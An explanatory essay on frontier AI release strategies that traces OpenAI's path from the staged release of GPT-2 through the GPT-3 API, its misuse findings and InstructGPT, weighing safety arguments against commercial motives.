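# How and why frontier AI developers changed their safety and release strategies

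## Ways to release a model, and the two arguments about caution

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable available. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are the best-known examples. A company's release strategy is how it decides who may use a trained model, in what form and how soon. Companies keep some models internal and release others to selected customers, to anyone with an internet connection, or as files that anyone can copy.

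Since 2019 the leading developers have repeatedly changed how they release models, sometimes becoming more cautious and sometimes less. They have usually said they changed because they learned what their models could do or what harm the models caused. Over the same years they also competed for users and investors and faced new laws, so that explanation needs checking. To check it, a reader has to know what each form of release lets a developer learn and undo, and what developers' arguments have been for releasing early or for waiting.

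### From internal use to open weights

A language model is largely a file of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts. Once the weights leave the developer's servers, anyone who has them and enough computing power can run, alter and copy the model.

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sorted the publicly announced systems of 2018 to 2022 into six levels of access. A fully closed system is available only to its developer. A staged release happens in steps, with time between them for research on harm. Hosted access lets people use the model through a website or app, and API (application programming interface) access lets them connect their own software to it. With both hosted and API access, the model runs on machines the developer controls. Downloadable models come with their weights, and fully open systems also come with the training data and code. Short of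 full openness, a developer can also limit who gets access, and the strict form of this is restricted release, which admits only vetted organisations or users.

After the release, the developer's position depends on the form it chose:

| Form of release | What the developer can observe | What it can change | What it can take back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment | Use by its own staff and systems | The model and all its safeguards | The whole model, unless the weights leak |
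| Restricted release through its own servers | Use by a small, known group | The model, its safeguards and the terms of use | Any user's access |
| Public app or API | Requests and answers across a large public | The model, filters and limits on use | Any account, or the whole service |
| Open weights | Little beyond what users report or publish | Later versions only | No copy that someone has already downloaded |

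Internal deployment gives the developer the most control over a system and outsiders the narrowest view of it. If outsiders know about the system at all, it is through examples the company has picked, which Solaiman notes reveal little about its wider abilities or social effects.

Restricted release lets a developer bring in outside users and keep the power to cut them off. The weak point is choosing those users. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) points out that the developer has to work out who the right users are, and may shut out people whose contribution nobody foresaw. Users who get in can share their passwords, or the weights themselves if they receive them.

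A public API lets the developer see much more of how people actually use a model while keeping control of the weights. The developer can log requests, cap their number, block an account or replace the model with a corrected version. Users give up some privacy, and the model they rely on may change without notice. The developer's control is also incomplete. If customers can fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own data, that training can override the safeguards even when the customer intends no harm.

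Open weights remove most of this control. A hosting site can delete the file to limit its spread, but copies on private machines keep working, and their owners can remove the filters. In return, outside researchers can examine the model far more closely than an API allows. The cost of hardware is some barrier to misuse. Solaiman and colleagues estimated in early 2025 that the processors needed to run Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, would cost at least $200,000. But this barrier is unreliable because developers also publish small models, trained to imitate larger ones, that run on a personal computer.

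Plans for a gradual release can also fail outright. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights. According to Solaiman's 2023 account, the weights leaked twelve days later.

### The Collingridge dilemma

As a model spreads further, its developer can learn more about it but can undo less. David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy at the University of Aston in England, described the general problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early in a technology's life, people can control it, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. And "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow", as he wrote in a passage quoted in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*.

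Later writers have applied the dilemma to AI. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) cites the legal scholar G'sell's observation that many risks of generative AI became apparent only after wide deployment. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) says that developers keep deploying AI in critical infrastructure, where people may recognise a problem only after it has done significant damage.

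A model can become hard to control even when there is no physical obstacle. A developer can switch off an API at once, but by the time it wants to, other businesses may have built products on it and the developer may depend on the revenue. Collingridge called this entrenchment.

He did not think the dilemma was hopeless. In Genus and Stirling's reconstruction, he advised choosing decisions that are easy to correct, by taking small steps, keeping fixed costs low, building many small units instead of a few large ones, and keeping more than one technical option open. His examples of the opposite included nuclear power, system-built tower blocks and the US space shuttle, where long lead times and heavy investment made mistakes slow and expensive to repair. He also thought competition made correction harder, because rivals trying to perfect the same technology stop exploring alternatives and the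 people with influence over it become less critical. In AI, competition is one of the pressures that push developers towards early release, and it may then weaken their ability to act on what they learn from the release.

### The argument for learning by deployment

If nobody can foresee a technology's effects, one option is to discover them while the technology is still weak. OpenAI calls this policy iterative deployment. The company releases successive models early and uses what it learns from real use to make the next one safer.

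OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) argues that testing before release can prevent foreseeable harms but cannot predict all the ways people will use or abuse a model. The company therefore releases each system to a steadily widening group through its own services and API, where it can see misuse and act on it. It then bases its next safeguards on the misuse it finds rather than on theories about misuse. Gradual release also gives people outside the company time to adjust, and those who have used the technology can help decide its rules with a better understanding of it.

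OpenAI could also point to its experience with its API, which opened in June 2020. Looking back on the first two years, it reported that misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most, and that it had found limits in the existing tests for language models. On this account, OpenAI would have built defences against the wrong dangers if it had kept its models in the laboratory. But OpenAI made the decision to release and earned money from it, which is a reason to look for outside confirmation.

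On this view, waiting is also dangerous. If the public first encounters AI once it is much more capable, people will have had no practice in handling it, and the institutions that might regulate it will have only forecasts to guide them.

### The argument for holding back

The opposing argument starts from harms that nobody could learn from afterwards. Bostrom's 2002 philosophy paper *Existential Risks* defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. People learned to manage car accidents, epidemics and industrial disasters by living through many of them. With an existential risk, Bostrom wrote, "There is no opportunity to learn from errors", so the only workable approach is foresight and a willingness to pay for prevention before the danger is proven.

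Bostrom's historical example is the first atomic bomb test, which some people at the time worried might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk, because people can only act on the best estimate they have when they decide. So a good outcome does not by itself show that the decision was sound, and the same is true when a developer releases a model and no harm follows.

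The argument applies to any harm that happens faster than people can respond, not only to extinction. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that in complex systems generally, an early intervention based on limited information may prevent a harm that a later, better-informed one cannot. For example, if a developer publishes a model's weights and discovers a dangerous ability a month later, the discovery may help it improve the next model, but it cannot recall the copies already downloaded.

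The argument sets no limit on caution. No developer can prove a model harmless in advance, and a developer that waits for proof may wait indefinitely while a less careful rival releases something similar. So the practical dispute is about which harms a particular model could cause, and how bad and how reversible they would be. Hardly anyone would apply Bostrom's standard to a chatbot that writes poor essays. The standard is easier to defend for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon. The hard cases are models whose abilities in such fields nobody has measured well.

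### OpenAI's two pictures of progress

OpenAI has tied the choice between these arguments to a forecast about how AI will develop. Its 2025 statement *How we think about safety and alignment* says that the company used to expect a discontinuous path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that matches people across most intellectual work. On that path, AI systems solve toy problems until one of them is suddenly able to change the world. Developers can learn little about that system from present models, so they can only practice for it by treating weak systems with more caution than their apparent power calls for. OpenAI cites its initial refusal to release GPT-2 as an example of this caution, though it gave this explanation six years after the decision.

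OpenAI now expects continuous progress, with the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. On this view, each model is similar enough to its successor that developers can learn something about the next system from the current one, and the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one in use. OpenAI had already argued for gradual release in its 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*. In the later statement, it concluded that, on the continuous view, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

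The forecast that capability will rise smoothly is not enough to support that conclusion. Capability can rise smoothly and still reach a level at which a single mistake is intolerable. Lessons from one model may also not apply to the next, and OpenAI concedes that insights from earlier models are useful but not definitive for later ones. Smooth progress is a reason to take small steps, but not necessarily fast ones, and a developer could accept the forecast and still wait a year between models. The forecast also supports what a company with a product to sell would want to do anyway. It may still be true, but OpenAI's belief in it is weaker evidence than it would be if the forecast went against the company's commercial interests.

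In the statement, OpenAI says it might adopt a different policy if a model's risks became unacceptable relative to its benefits. It might then limit the model to constrained environments or trusted users, or release only the tools the model had developed, not the model itself.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a chatbot fails in a particular way at random, once in every 100,000 conversations (an invented figure), and somebody notices each failure. If p is the chance of failure in one conversation, the chance of at least one failure in n conversations is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

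If a failure occurs on average once in 100,000 conversations, testing 10,000 conversations before release has about a 9.5% chance of finding it. A limited release of 100,000 conversations has about a 63% chance. In a public service with a million conversations a day, the failure would occur about ten times a day. The developer would need to test about 300,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure before release.

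A limited release is plainly the better course when the failure is a wrong refund, which the company can correct with an apology. The limited release produces about one wrong refund on average and gives the developer a better than even chance of finding the fault before the wider public does. If the developer skips that stage and takes a week to repair the fault in public, it has about seventy wrong refunds to correct. Delaying the product for months of further tests would probably be worse for everyone than the fault.

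Suppose instead that the failure is giving working instructions for a pathogen to someone able to follow them. The limited release has the same 63% chance of finding the fault, but only by letting the harm happen. Finding no fault would not be very reassuring either, because a fault this rare has about a 37% chance of not appearing in 100,000 conversations. For this kind of harm, the developer needs tests in which a failure hurts nobody, or a safeguard that still works when the model fails. Without either, it has good reason to withhold the model.

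How a developer releases a model also affects the total number of failures. If users reach the model through an API, the developer can fix a problem for all of them at once, but if the weights are open, any copy that its owner doesn't update keeps failing at the old rate.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at Anthropic, addresses the same gap between testing and deployment. Developers typically test a model on hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. Instead of only counting failures, the researchers measured the probability of a harmful answer to each query, which can be slightly above zero even when the model refuses almost every time. If these probabilities are p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), and much of the risk often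 comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities. The researchers took the ten highest probabilities in a small test and converted them to a scale on which the extreme values lie roughly on a straight line against the logarithm of the number of queries, then extended the line to larger numbers of queries.

Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk of misuse, such as requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals, across 90,000 queries. They came within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of these forecasts. When they forecast the risk from the single worst query, they underestimated it 34% of the time. Their method assumes that the test queries resemble the real ones, and their misuse experiments left out attackers who adapt to the model's answers. Even so, the result counts against the claim that only release can reveal rare failures. It is weaker evidence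 against the other half of OpenAI's case, which concerns failures nobody has thought of, because a tester has to name a behaviour before measuring how likely it is.

### Four questions about a change of strategy

A developer usually gives a reason when it changes its release strategy, and four questions help to test that reason. What did the developer expect before the change? What did it then observe? What other pressures did it face, such as a rival's product, a need for money, a lawsuit or a new law? What did it change, and what did it or others lose as a result?

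The question about expectations comes first because evidence can only surprise a developer that had predicted something else, preferably in writing. Cost matters because it distinguishes commitments from announcements. A company loses revenue when it holds back a finished product but may lose nothing by rewording a policy.

A company's stated reason for a release decision is evidence of the cause, but not proof. Solaiman and colleagues observe that developers rarely if ever share how they reach these decisions, so outsiders see the decision and the explanation but not the deliberation. They also list competitive pressure towards faster deployment and wider access as a factor in how well a deployer can manage misuse. A single decision can have several motives. Solaiman notes that developers may withhold training code and technical details because of competition, intellectual property or misuse,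 and an outside observer cannot tell which reason weighed most. Access to language models narrowed after GPT-2, and large companies tended to keep their more powerful models closed. She found the reason for this similarly unclear, since it might reflect the greater risk of those models or simply the number of large companies able to build and close them.

Even a developer's own staff may find it hard to separate safety motives from commercial ones. OpenAI reported that basic safety research significantly improved the commercial usefulness of its systems, so a developer can adopt a safety measure sincerely and still profit from it.

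Timing can help show whether new evidence or competition led a developer to change its strategy. New evidence is a more plausible explanation if the developer acted soon after the evidence arrived, before any rival put pressure on it, and at some expense. It is less plausible if the developer had known the same facts for a year and acted the week after a competitor's launch. Timing can still mislead, because a company may learn something important about its model and lose customers to a rival in the same month.

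## GPT-2: a model withheld, then released in stages (2019)

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. The full version had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), more than ten times as many as its predecessor, GPT. GPT-2 could continue from an opening sentence in the same style for a page or more. OpenAI estimated in its announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), that the model produced reasonable text about half the time on subjects common in its training data, such as Brexit. It did worse on technical subjects, and it sometimes repeated itself or described fires burning under water.

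OpenAI worried that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, fill social media with abusive or faked posts, and produce spam and phishing messages. It therefore withheld the full model's weights, the training data and the training code. It published a technical paper and a much smaller version with 124 million parameters.

OpenAI called this an experiment and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew that some other researchers could reproduce the model, but expected that withholding the weights would initially limit how many groups could publish such a model and give the field more time to discuss the consequences. It promised to return to the question in six months.

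### The release steps and the research partners

The February announcement contained no schedule for larger versions. OpenAI first described a plan of "staged release" in an update that May, and it then published the model in increasing sizes:

| Date (2019) | Size released | Published with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, part of the training data, a simple detector |
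| August | 774 million | A report on the release and a template contract for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector and an updated report |

OpenAI finished the staged release of GPT-2 on 5 November 2019, and the technology news site Synced (2019) covered it that day. OpenAI released all four versions as open weights.

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the staged release as a way to allow time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. During that time, OpenAI gave four outside institutions access to the larger models. Cornell University studied whether readers believed the models' text, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied use by extremists. The University of Oregon studied bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied how to detect generated text.

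*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports the results and summarizes the partners' contract. Most of its authors worked at OpenAI. Partners had to send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it to a publisher, and they needed OpenAI's approval to publish, which OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds. That limit gave partners some protection, but they still depended on the developer they were assessing. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* later proposed that a neutral board choose who gets early access, so that auditors would not fear losing it after an unflattering result.

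### How credible readers found the text

Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain ran two kinds of experiment, both based on a New York Times article about the American seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. In the first, GPT-2 continued the article from its first one or two sentences, and they kept the most convincing results. They rejected stories with grammatical mistakes, factual errors or sudden changes of subject, according to the *Appendix* (2020) to their later paper, *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate*. They surveyed about 500 people for each model size through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks.

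Readers found the selected stories from the 355-million-parameter model credible about 66% of the time. The rate for the two larger models was about 75%, statistically similar to the rate for the real article. In August, OpenAI cited a group of readers in which 72% judged GPT-2's text credible, compared with 83% for the real article. OpenAI wrote that such results made it "generally more cautious" about releasing language models.

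This experiment simulated a propagandist with a human editor. But the fear in February had been about automation, so in October Kreps and McCain reported a second experiment without the editor. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each model, and a program removed stray advertisements and similar clutter. For each model, 200 people read one story each and rated its believability, accuracy and clarity from 1 to 4. The researchers added the three ratings and converted the total to a scale from 1 to 10.

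The mean scores were 6.07 for the 355-million model, 6.72 for the 774-million model and 6.91 for the full model. The 355-million model scored significantly lower than the other two, but the difference between the 774-million and full models was not statistically significant. Kreps and McCain expected that difference to become significant with more respondents, and 19 of the 200 readers gave the full model top marks on all three questions, against 14 for the 774-million model. All the stories were based on the same article, so the scores may not carry over to other subjects.

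Readers often noticed mistakes but explained them away because the story seemed plausible. Bigger models improved accuracy more than believability, and believability mattered more to readers. This helps explain why the scores rose so little with size.

In November OpenAI cited the full model's small gain over the 774-million-parameter model as a reason to release it. But the previous step had brought a larger gain, from 6.07 to 6.72, and OpenAI had published the 774-million model about two months before this experiment measured it. Comparing each model only with the one before it can also make every step look small, even when the total gain is large.

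### How well detectors worked

Releasing GPT-2 would be less of a concern if platforms could reliably recognise its writing. OpenAI's first detector was a simple statistical classifier that used the frequency of single words and word pairs. On an even mix of human and machine text, where guessing gives 50%, it was right 88% of the time for the 124-million-parameter model but only 74% for the full one. Accuracy for the full model rose to 93% when the model sampled each word from only its 40 most likely candidates, but whoever generates the text controls that setting.

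For the final release, OpenAI built a stronger detector by training RoBERTa, a language model designed for analysing text, to distinguish human writing from generated text. It was about 95% accurate on the full model's output. Solaiman and colleagues tested it on 5,000 human passages and 5,000 generated ones for each combination of model size and generation method. Short texts were harder to classify, and accuracy passed 90% only at around 70 English words. Text from larger models was also harder to detect.

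A detector with 95% accuracy is much less useful than it sounds, because people wrote most online text in 2019. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 1% of a platform's million posts are synthetic and the detector classifies 95% of both kinds correctly. It would catch 9,500 of the 10,000 synthetic posts but also flag 49,500 human ones, so about five in six flagged posts would be human-written. At 99.9% accuracy, about nine in ten flagged posts would be synthetic. In August, OpenAI had estimated that a deployed system would probably need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy.

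OpenAI published the full model partly so that others could use it to build better detectors of machine-generated text. It also published its own detector, although it recognised that people could use the detector to learn how to evade detection.

### Extremist text and the search for misuse

At Middlebury, Alex Newhouse, Jason Blazakis and Kris McGuffie asked whether someone could turn GPT-2 into a propaganda tool by fine-tuning it. They collected texts from four ideologies: manifestos by white supremacist attackers, speeches by the leader of the Islamic State, Marxist-Leninist works and anarchist writings. They trained a separate copy of the model on each collection and generated about 50 long passages per copy, all starting with the same phrase about the greatest danger facing the world.

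The researchers had no direct measure of ideology, so they compared each model's most distinctive words with those of its sources and checked whether software could sort the passages by topic. The passages used their sources' vocabulary and mostly fell into clear groups. There were lapses, such as a white supremacist passage that attacked Christianity for several lines, apparently because the source manifesto had set out its opponents' arguments before answering them. The experiment showed that fine-tuning could produce consistent extremist text, but the researchers had not yet tested whether such text would persuade anyone or fool an expert.

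The researchers also ran a small test with Grover, a system from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington that both writes and detects fake news. Grover was much worse at detecting GPT-2's text once GPT-2 had been fine-tuned. But it almost never mistook human writing for machine writing, so the researchers argued that a network would be suspicious even if Grover flagged only one or two per cent of its posts.

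To look for misuse by real extremists, OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. Its staff found people discussing misuse, including spam and phishing, but found no code, documentation or actual cases of misuse. Most of those people seemed to know little about machine learning, and by mid-May there was less discussion. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that the threat from less skilled groups was not as immediate as they had thought.

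The search was poorly suited to finding well-funded criminals and state agencies, which do not usually plan on public forums. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not devote significant resources to countering them, and it knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2. Because the public had only the smaller models until November, the search also provided little direct evidence of how people would use the full model.

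### Why OpenAI released the full model

Some of these findings favoured release. The full model was only slightly more convincing than the one already public, and OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse. People were using the smaller versions to complete code, correct grammar and write poetry. Other findings did not favour release. Readers believed the text, fine-tuning worked for all four ideologies, and detectors were not good enough to use alone.

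OpenAI gave more weight to the first group, but it had not decided in advance what result would stop the release. In August it wrote that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model could change its plan, but it didn't specify how serious they would have to be, so it is hard to tell how much the studies determined the release date. Competition had also weakened the case for waiting, because other developers had released larger language models by November. OpenAI explained that it had kept to its staged plan to give the field a complete test case of staged release.

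### Hype, openness and replication

Critics had objected from the first week. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) described the reaction of academic language researchers as largely negative. Some thought the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had withheld it to get press coverage. Packt Hub, a technology site, collected posts in which the AI researcher Anima Anandkumar accused OpenAI, founded on a promise of openness, of doing the "opposite of open". Mark Riedl, another AI researcher, thought the decision made the work look more important while preventing others from replicating it.

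The accusation that OpenAI was seeking publicity had some basis. The company had given selected news outlets limited access to a demonstration (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). OpenAI's staff also believed that media attention after the announcement had prompted the early forum talk about misuse. None of this shows that the company's concern was insincere, but the way it announced the danger seems to have interested some of the people it feared would misuse the model.

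Although other outside writers objected, The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended OpenAI's decision to withhold the full model. It argued that fake media had never been easier to make and that people had never relied more on social media for the truth.

Critics had objected that others could easily copy GPT-2, and by August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated it. One student, Connor Leahy of the Technical University of Munich, planned to publish his version but changed his mind after talking with other researchers. In an *Addendum* evaluating his model, he conceded that it was imperfect but thought it might still save someone computing power in building a better one.

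Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, worked with colleagues to replicate GPT-2. They released the weights of their 1.5-billion-parameter model, *OpenGPT-2*, in August 2019, after OpenAI had released its 774-million-parameter version. The students had no previous experience in language modelling. They adapted Grover's code, rebuilt the training data from links shared on Reddit, and used computing time from Google that would have cost about $50,000. On most of the standard tests, their model predicted text about as well as OpenAI's.

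Gokaslan and colleagues argued that OpenAI's strategy relied on the model being hard to replicate, and that if two beginners could do it, many others could too. They also thought large language models were the best available defence against text from similar models. Solaiman and colleagues agreed that releasing models could help defenders, but said it also helped attackers and that no defence was impenetrable. The two sides disagreed less about replication. OpenAI had acknowledged in February that replication was possible, and now wrote that secrecy could not work once it had described the model and released the smaller versions.

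For about six months, OpenAI's delay meant that anyone who wanted a model of this size had to train one, which took money and some skill. That probably kept out the less capable groups that OpenAI expected its strategy to affect most. After August they could download the Brown model, so withholding OpenAI's version until November can have protected very little. Withholding the data also worked only briefly, because the students built a substitute dataset. By 2023 people were downloading it nearly 500,000 times a month, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes* (2023).

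### The dispute of 2025

In its 2025 statement on safety, OpenAI attributed its "outsized caution" over GPT-2 to its old belief in sudden progress.

Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release and later led OpenAI's policy research, objected on X. As Nolan reported in March 2025, Brundage called the release "100% consistent" with iterative deployment because OpenAI had published the model in steps and shared lessons at each one. He denied that a belief in sudden progress had played any part, and said that many security experts had thanked the company for its caution at the time. He also feared readers would conclude that developers should keep releasing models unless someone has overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

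Brundage had an interest in defending his own work, and OpenAI had an interest in defending a policy of early release that, as The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* remarked, suited its commercial strategy. The documents from 2019 are a better guide because they predate the argument.

OpenAI's statements mostly support Brundage on motive. The February announcement does not mention AGI. It lists fake news, impersonation, abuse and spam as risks, none of which requires a sudden leap in capability. In August OpenAI wrote that the problems of large models would "grow, rather than diminish, over time", which fits gradual progress at least as well as a sudden leap.

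The phrase "outsized caution" has more support. In February OpenAI presented its decision to withhold the model partly as preparation for safety concerns that it expected to grow. In November it completed the staged release to help future developers, even though larger models were already public. So part of the caution was practice for later systems, as OpenAI now maintains, but a developer that expects steady progress also has reason to practise.

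Brundage's "100% consistent" is also too strong. In February, OpenAI had not announced a staged plan; it had only released a smaller model and promised to discuss the matter again. The method also differed from what the company later called iterative deployment. In 2019, OpenAI already had the strongest version but first published the weights of weaker ones, which it could not recall, while it watched public forums for trouble. Under the later policy, it keeps successive models on its own servers. In both cases OpenAI took small steps and learned between them, but in 2019 it held back the full model for nine months while it learned.

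### Whether the caution was a mistake

OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse in 2019. As with Bostrom's example of the first atomic test, the outcome alone cannot settle whether OpenAI should have released everything in February. To call the caution a mistake, a critic would have to show that OpenAI could have known then that the risk was negligible, or that waiting did more harm than the risk justified.

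The most likely explanation for the absence of visible harm is that GPT-2 was too unreliable to be much use to propagandists. Solaiman and colleagues noted that getting consistently convincing messages from a model was still difficult without a lot of human supervision. Misuse may also have happened where OpenAI could not see it. The staged release may have helped by giving people time to prepare, but there is little evidence for this. The Brown weights were public from August, and OpenAI had still seen no misuse by November, although two or three months is a short test.

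In February OpenAI had a model that wrote more convincingly than any it had built before, and no good measure of how people would abuse it. It could withhold the model and release it later, but it could not undo a release. The delay kept outside researchers from checking the full model, and two students used months' worth of donated computing to rebuild it. OpenAI probably gave up little revenue, since it had not yet opened its API. Withholding the model was therefore a reasonable decision in February, but much harder to justify after August.

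In 2024, Jack Clark, who had worked on the release and later moved to Anthropic, compared the decision to a trade in a financial market, where an investor can be right about what will happen and still have little chance of predicting when. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) notes that by then anyone could train a model of GPT-2's class for about $20.

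## GPT-3 to GPT-4: learning from users and from ChatGPT (2020–2023)

On 11 June 2020, seven months after releasing the full GPT-2, OpenAI announced its first commercial product, an API for a new family of language models called GPT-3. The largest version had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI did not publish the weights. Developers applied for access, sent text to the model over the internet and got back a continuation.

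In the announcement, OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for selling access instead of publishing the model. The income would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. The models were so expensive to run that publishing them would have benefited mainly large companies. An API let OpenAI respond to misuse. The company could not predict what people would do with GPT-3, so it thought starting with a few users and adding others later was "inherently safer" than publishing a model it could not withdraw.

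OpenAI listed revenue first among its reasons, and in September OpenAI (2020) announced that it had also licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for Microsoft's own products. Keeping the weights private helped with both revenue and safety, so that choice alone doesn't show which mattered more. The limits OpenAI placed on its customers are better evidence of its priorities. A company interested only in sales would have had less reason to make developers wait or reject their products, although it might still have feared a scandal or lacked the computing capacity to serve everyone at once.

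### How OpenAI reviewed applications, and why it stopped

OpenAI reviewed each product built on GPT-3 before the developer could launch it. The company asked who would use the product, how the developer would deal with misuse, and how open-ended it was. It considered tools especially easy to abuse if they let anyone generate large amounts of text from any prompt. A tool was safer if it kept to one topic, limited the length of its outputs or had a person check them. On its review form, OpenAI told developers to expect an approval, a request for more information or a refusal, typically within two business days.

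OpenAI also capped how much text each customer could generate and how quickly, and it banned some products altogether. In February 2021 it made clear that it did not allow generators of tweets or Instagram posts, according to the list of past changes in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026). A month later, OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021) reported more than 300 applications and an average of 4.5 billion words a day. That was too much text for staff to read, although they could still review the applications themselves.

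Over the next two years OpenAI removed most of these checks:

| Date | Rule for developers |
|---|---|
| June 2020 | They need OpenAI's approval to join, and again before launching a product |
| November 2021 | In supported countries they can join without a waitlist, but still need approval to launch |
| October 2022 | They submit a product for review but can launch without waiting for the answer |
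| November 2022 | They no longer have to register products, and OpenAI monitors use for violations |

OpenAI (2021) said it could end the waitlist because its safeguards had improved, including a free content filter and models that followed instructions more reliably. At the same time, it prohibited adult content because its system could not reliably tell harmful uses from acceptable ones. In March 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* attributed the end of pre-launch review to better automated monitoring. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the change on 1 March, along with terms he called "more developer-friendly" (Gizmodo, 2023).

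OpenAI gave no figures in these announcements for how much misuse its monitoring caught or missed, so outsiders could not check the explanation. OpenAI had stopped requiring registration by 9 November 2022, three weeks before it launched ChatGPT, so the competition that followed ChatGPT cannot have been the cause. The cause may have been ordinary growth, since reviewing every product by hand takes more work as the number of customers rises.

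### The misuse OpenAI feared and the misuse it found

OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) compares the company's early fears with what happened. OpenAI had paid particular attention to influence operations, in which a government or political group spreads misleading content, often while hiding its role. In earlier operations, people had written long misleading texts by hand. GPT-3 could write them instead, so OpenAI limited the length of the model's outputs. It also built its rules and detection systems around the risks it expected, such as misleading political content and malware written with Codex, its coding model.

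By March 2022, OpenAI had stopped hundreds of actors who were trying to misuse GPT-3 for a wide range of purposes. Some used the model to promote dubious medical products through spam, and others to role-play racist fantasies. OpenAI had either not foreseen these uses or not expected them to be so common. It also tested longer outputs with a few customers and found that the length limit had little effect on violations of its rules. It came to think that short posts might be the greater risk, because they could draw attention to existing misleading content.

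OpenAI had designed its detection to look for propaganda, so its report of so much other misuse is fairly convincing. The evidence that propaganda was rare is weaker, because a competent propagandist would try to look like an ordinary customer, and OpenAI had already banned some of the products most useful to propagandists, such as tweet generators. OpenAI also published no counts for each kind of misuse.

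Some of the more serious misuse came later. OpenAI (2024) reported that it had worked with Microsoft to disrupt state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. It argued that if the weights had been public, the hackers could have run the models on their own machines and OpenAI would never have encountered them. This is an advantage of the API. The hackers' later appearance also means that misuse in 2022 was a poor guide to who would use stronger models.

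OpenAI was also dissatisfied with its evaluations, the tests it used to measure a model's risks. Academic researchers had built most of the benchmarks, rarely with commercial products in mind. Some were too narrow, covering only gender bias about occupations, for example, while others grouped very different harms together as "toxicity". Some used multiple-choice questions, although the danger came from what the model wrote freely. Others left out erotic content, which OpenAI had found correlated with misuse. The company built its own measures of toxicity and its own software for detecting prohibited content, and used both to improve the training data for later models. Its studies of wider social effects were less successful and often "raised more questions than answers".

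OpenAI admitted two mistakes. It had filtered toxic text from GPT-3's training data less aggressively than it might have, because it first thought of the model as an internal research project. It had also been slow to act on some misuse because it lacked a clear policy on it. A company could have found both problems before selling access, without help from users.

### InstructGPT

GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word on web pages, so it often continued a request instead of carrying it out. When researchers asked it in French for a short story about a frog travelling to ancient Greece, it replied with three more ideas for stories. Users had to phrase their prompts carefully or include examples to get what they wanted.

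*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-3 to follow instructions. The method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), had three steps:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them.
2. Contractors ranked several answers to the same prompt, and OpenAI trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer they would prefer.
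3. GPT-3 generated new answers, the reward model scored them, and OpenAI adjusted GPT-3 to produce answers with higher scores.

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors. Many of the prompts came from customers who had tried an earlier version of the model on the API's test page, where OpenAI notified them that it might use their data for training.

OpenAI called the resulting models InstructGPT. On prompts from customers whose data had not been used in training, contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, contractors preferred InstructGPT about 85% of the time, or about 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples to help it follow instructions. In tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the source text, InstructGPT made up information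 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

Another comparison is more direct evidence for learning by deployment. OpenAI also trained GPT-3 on two public collections of academic language tasks, called FLAN and T0, and compared each model with a common baseline on customers' prompts. InstructGPT won 73% of its comparisons, while the FLAN model won 30% and the T0 model won 27%. The academic collections were largely tasks such as classification and question answering, but nearly half of the customers' prompts asked the model to write something. InstructGPT had an advantage because its training prompts came from the same source as the test prompts. But those prompts also reflected the work customers wanted done, which OpenAI could not have learned from the public datasets.

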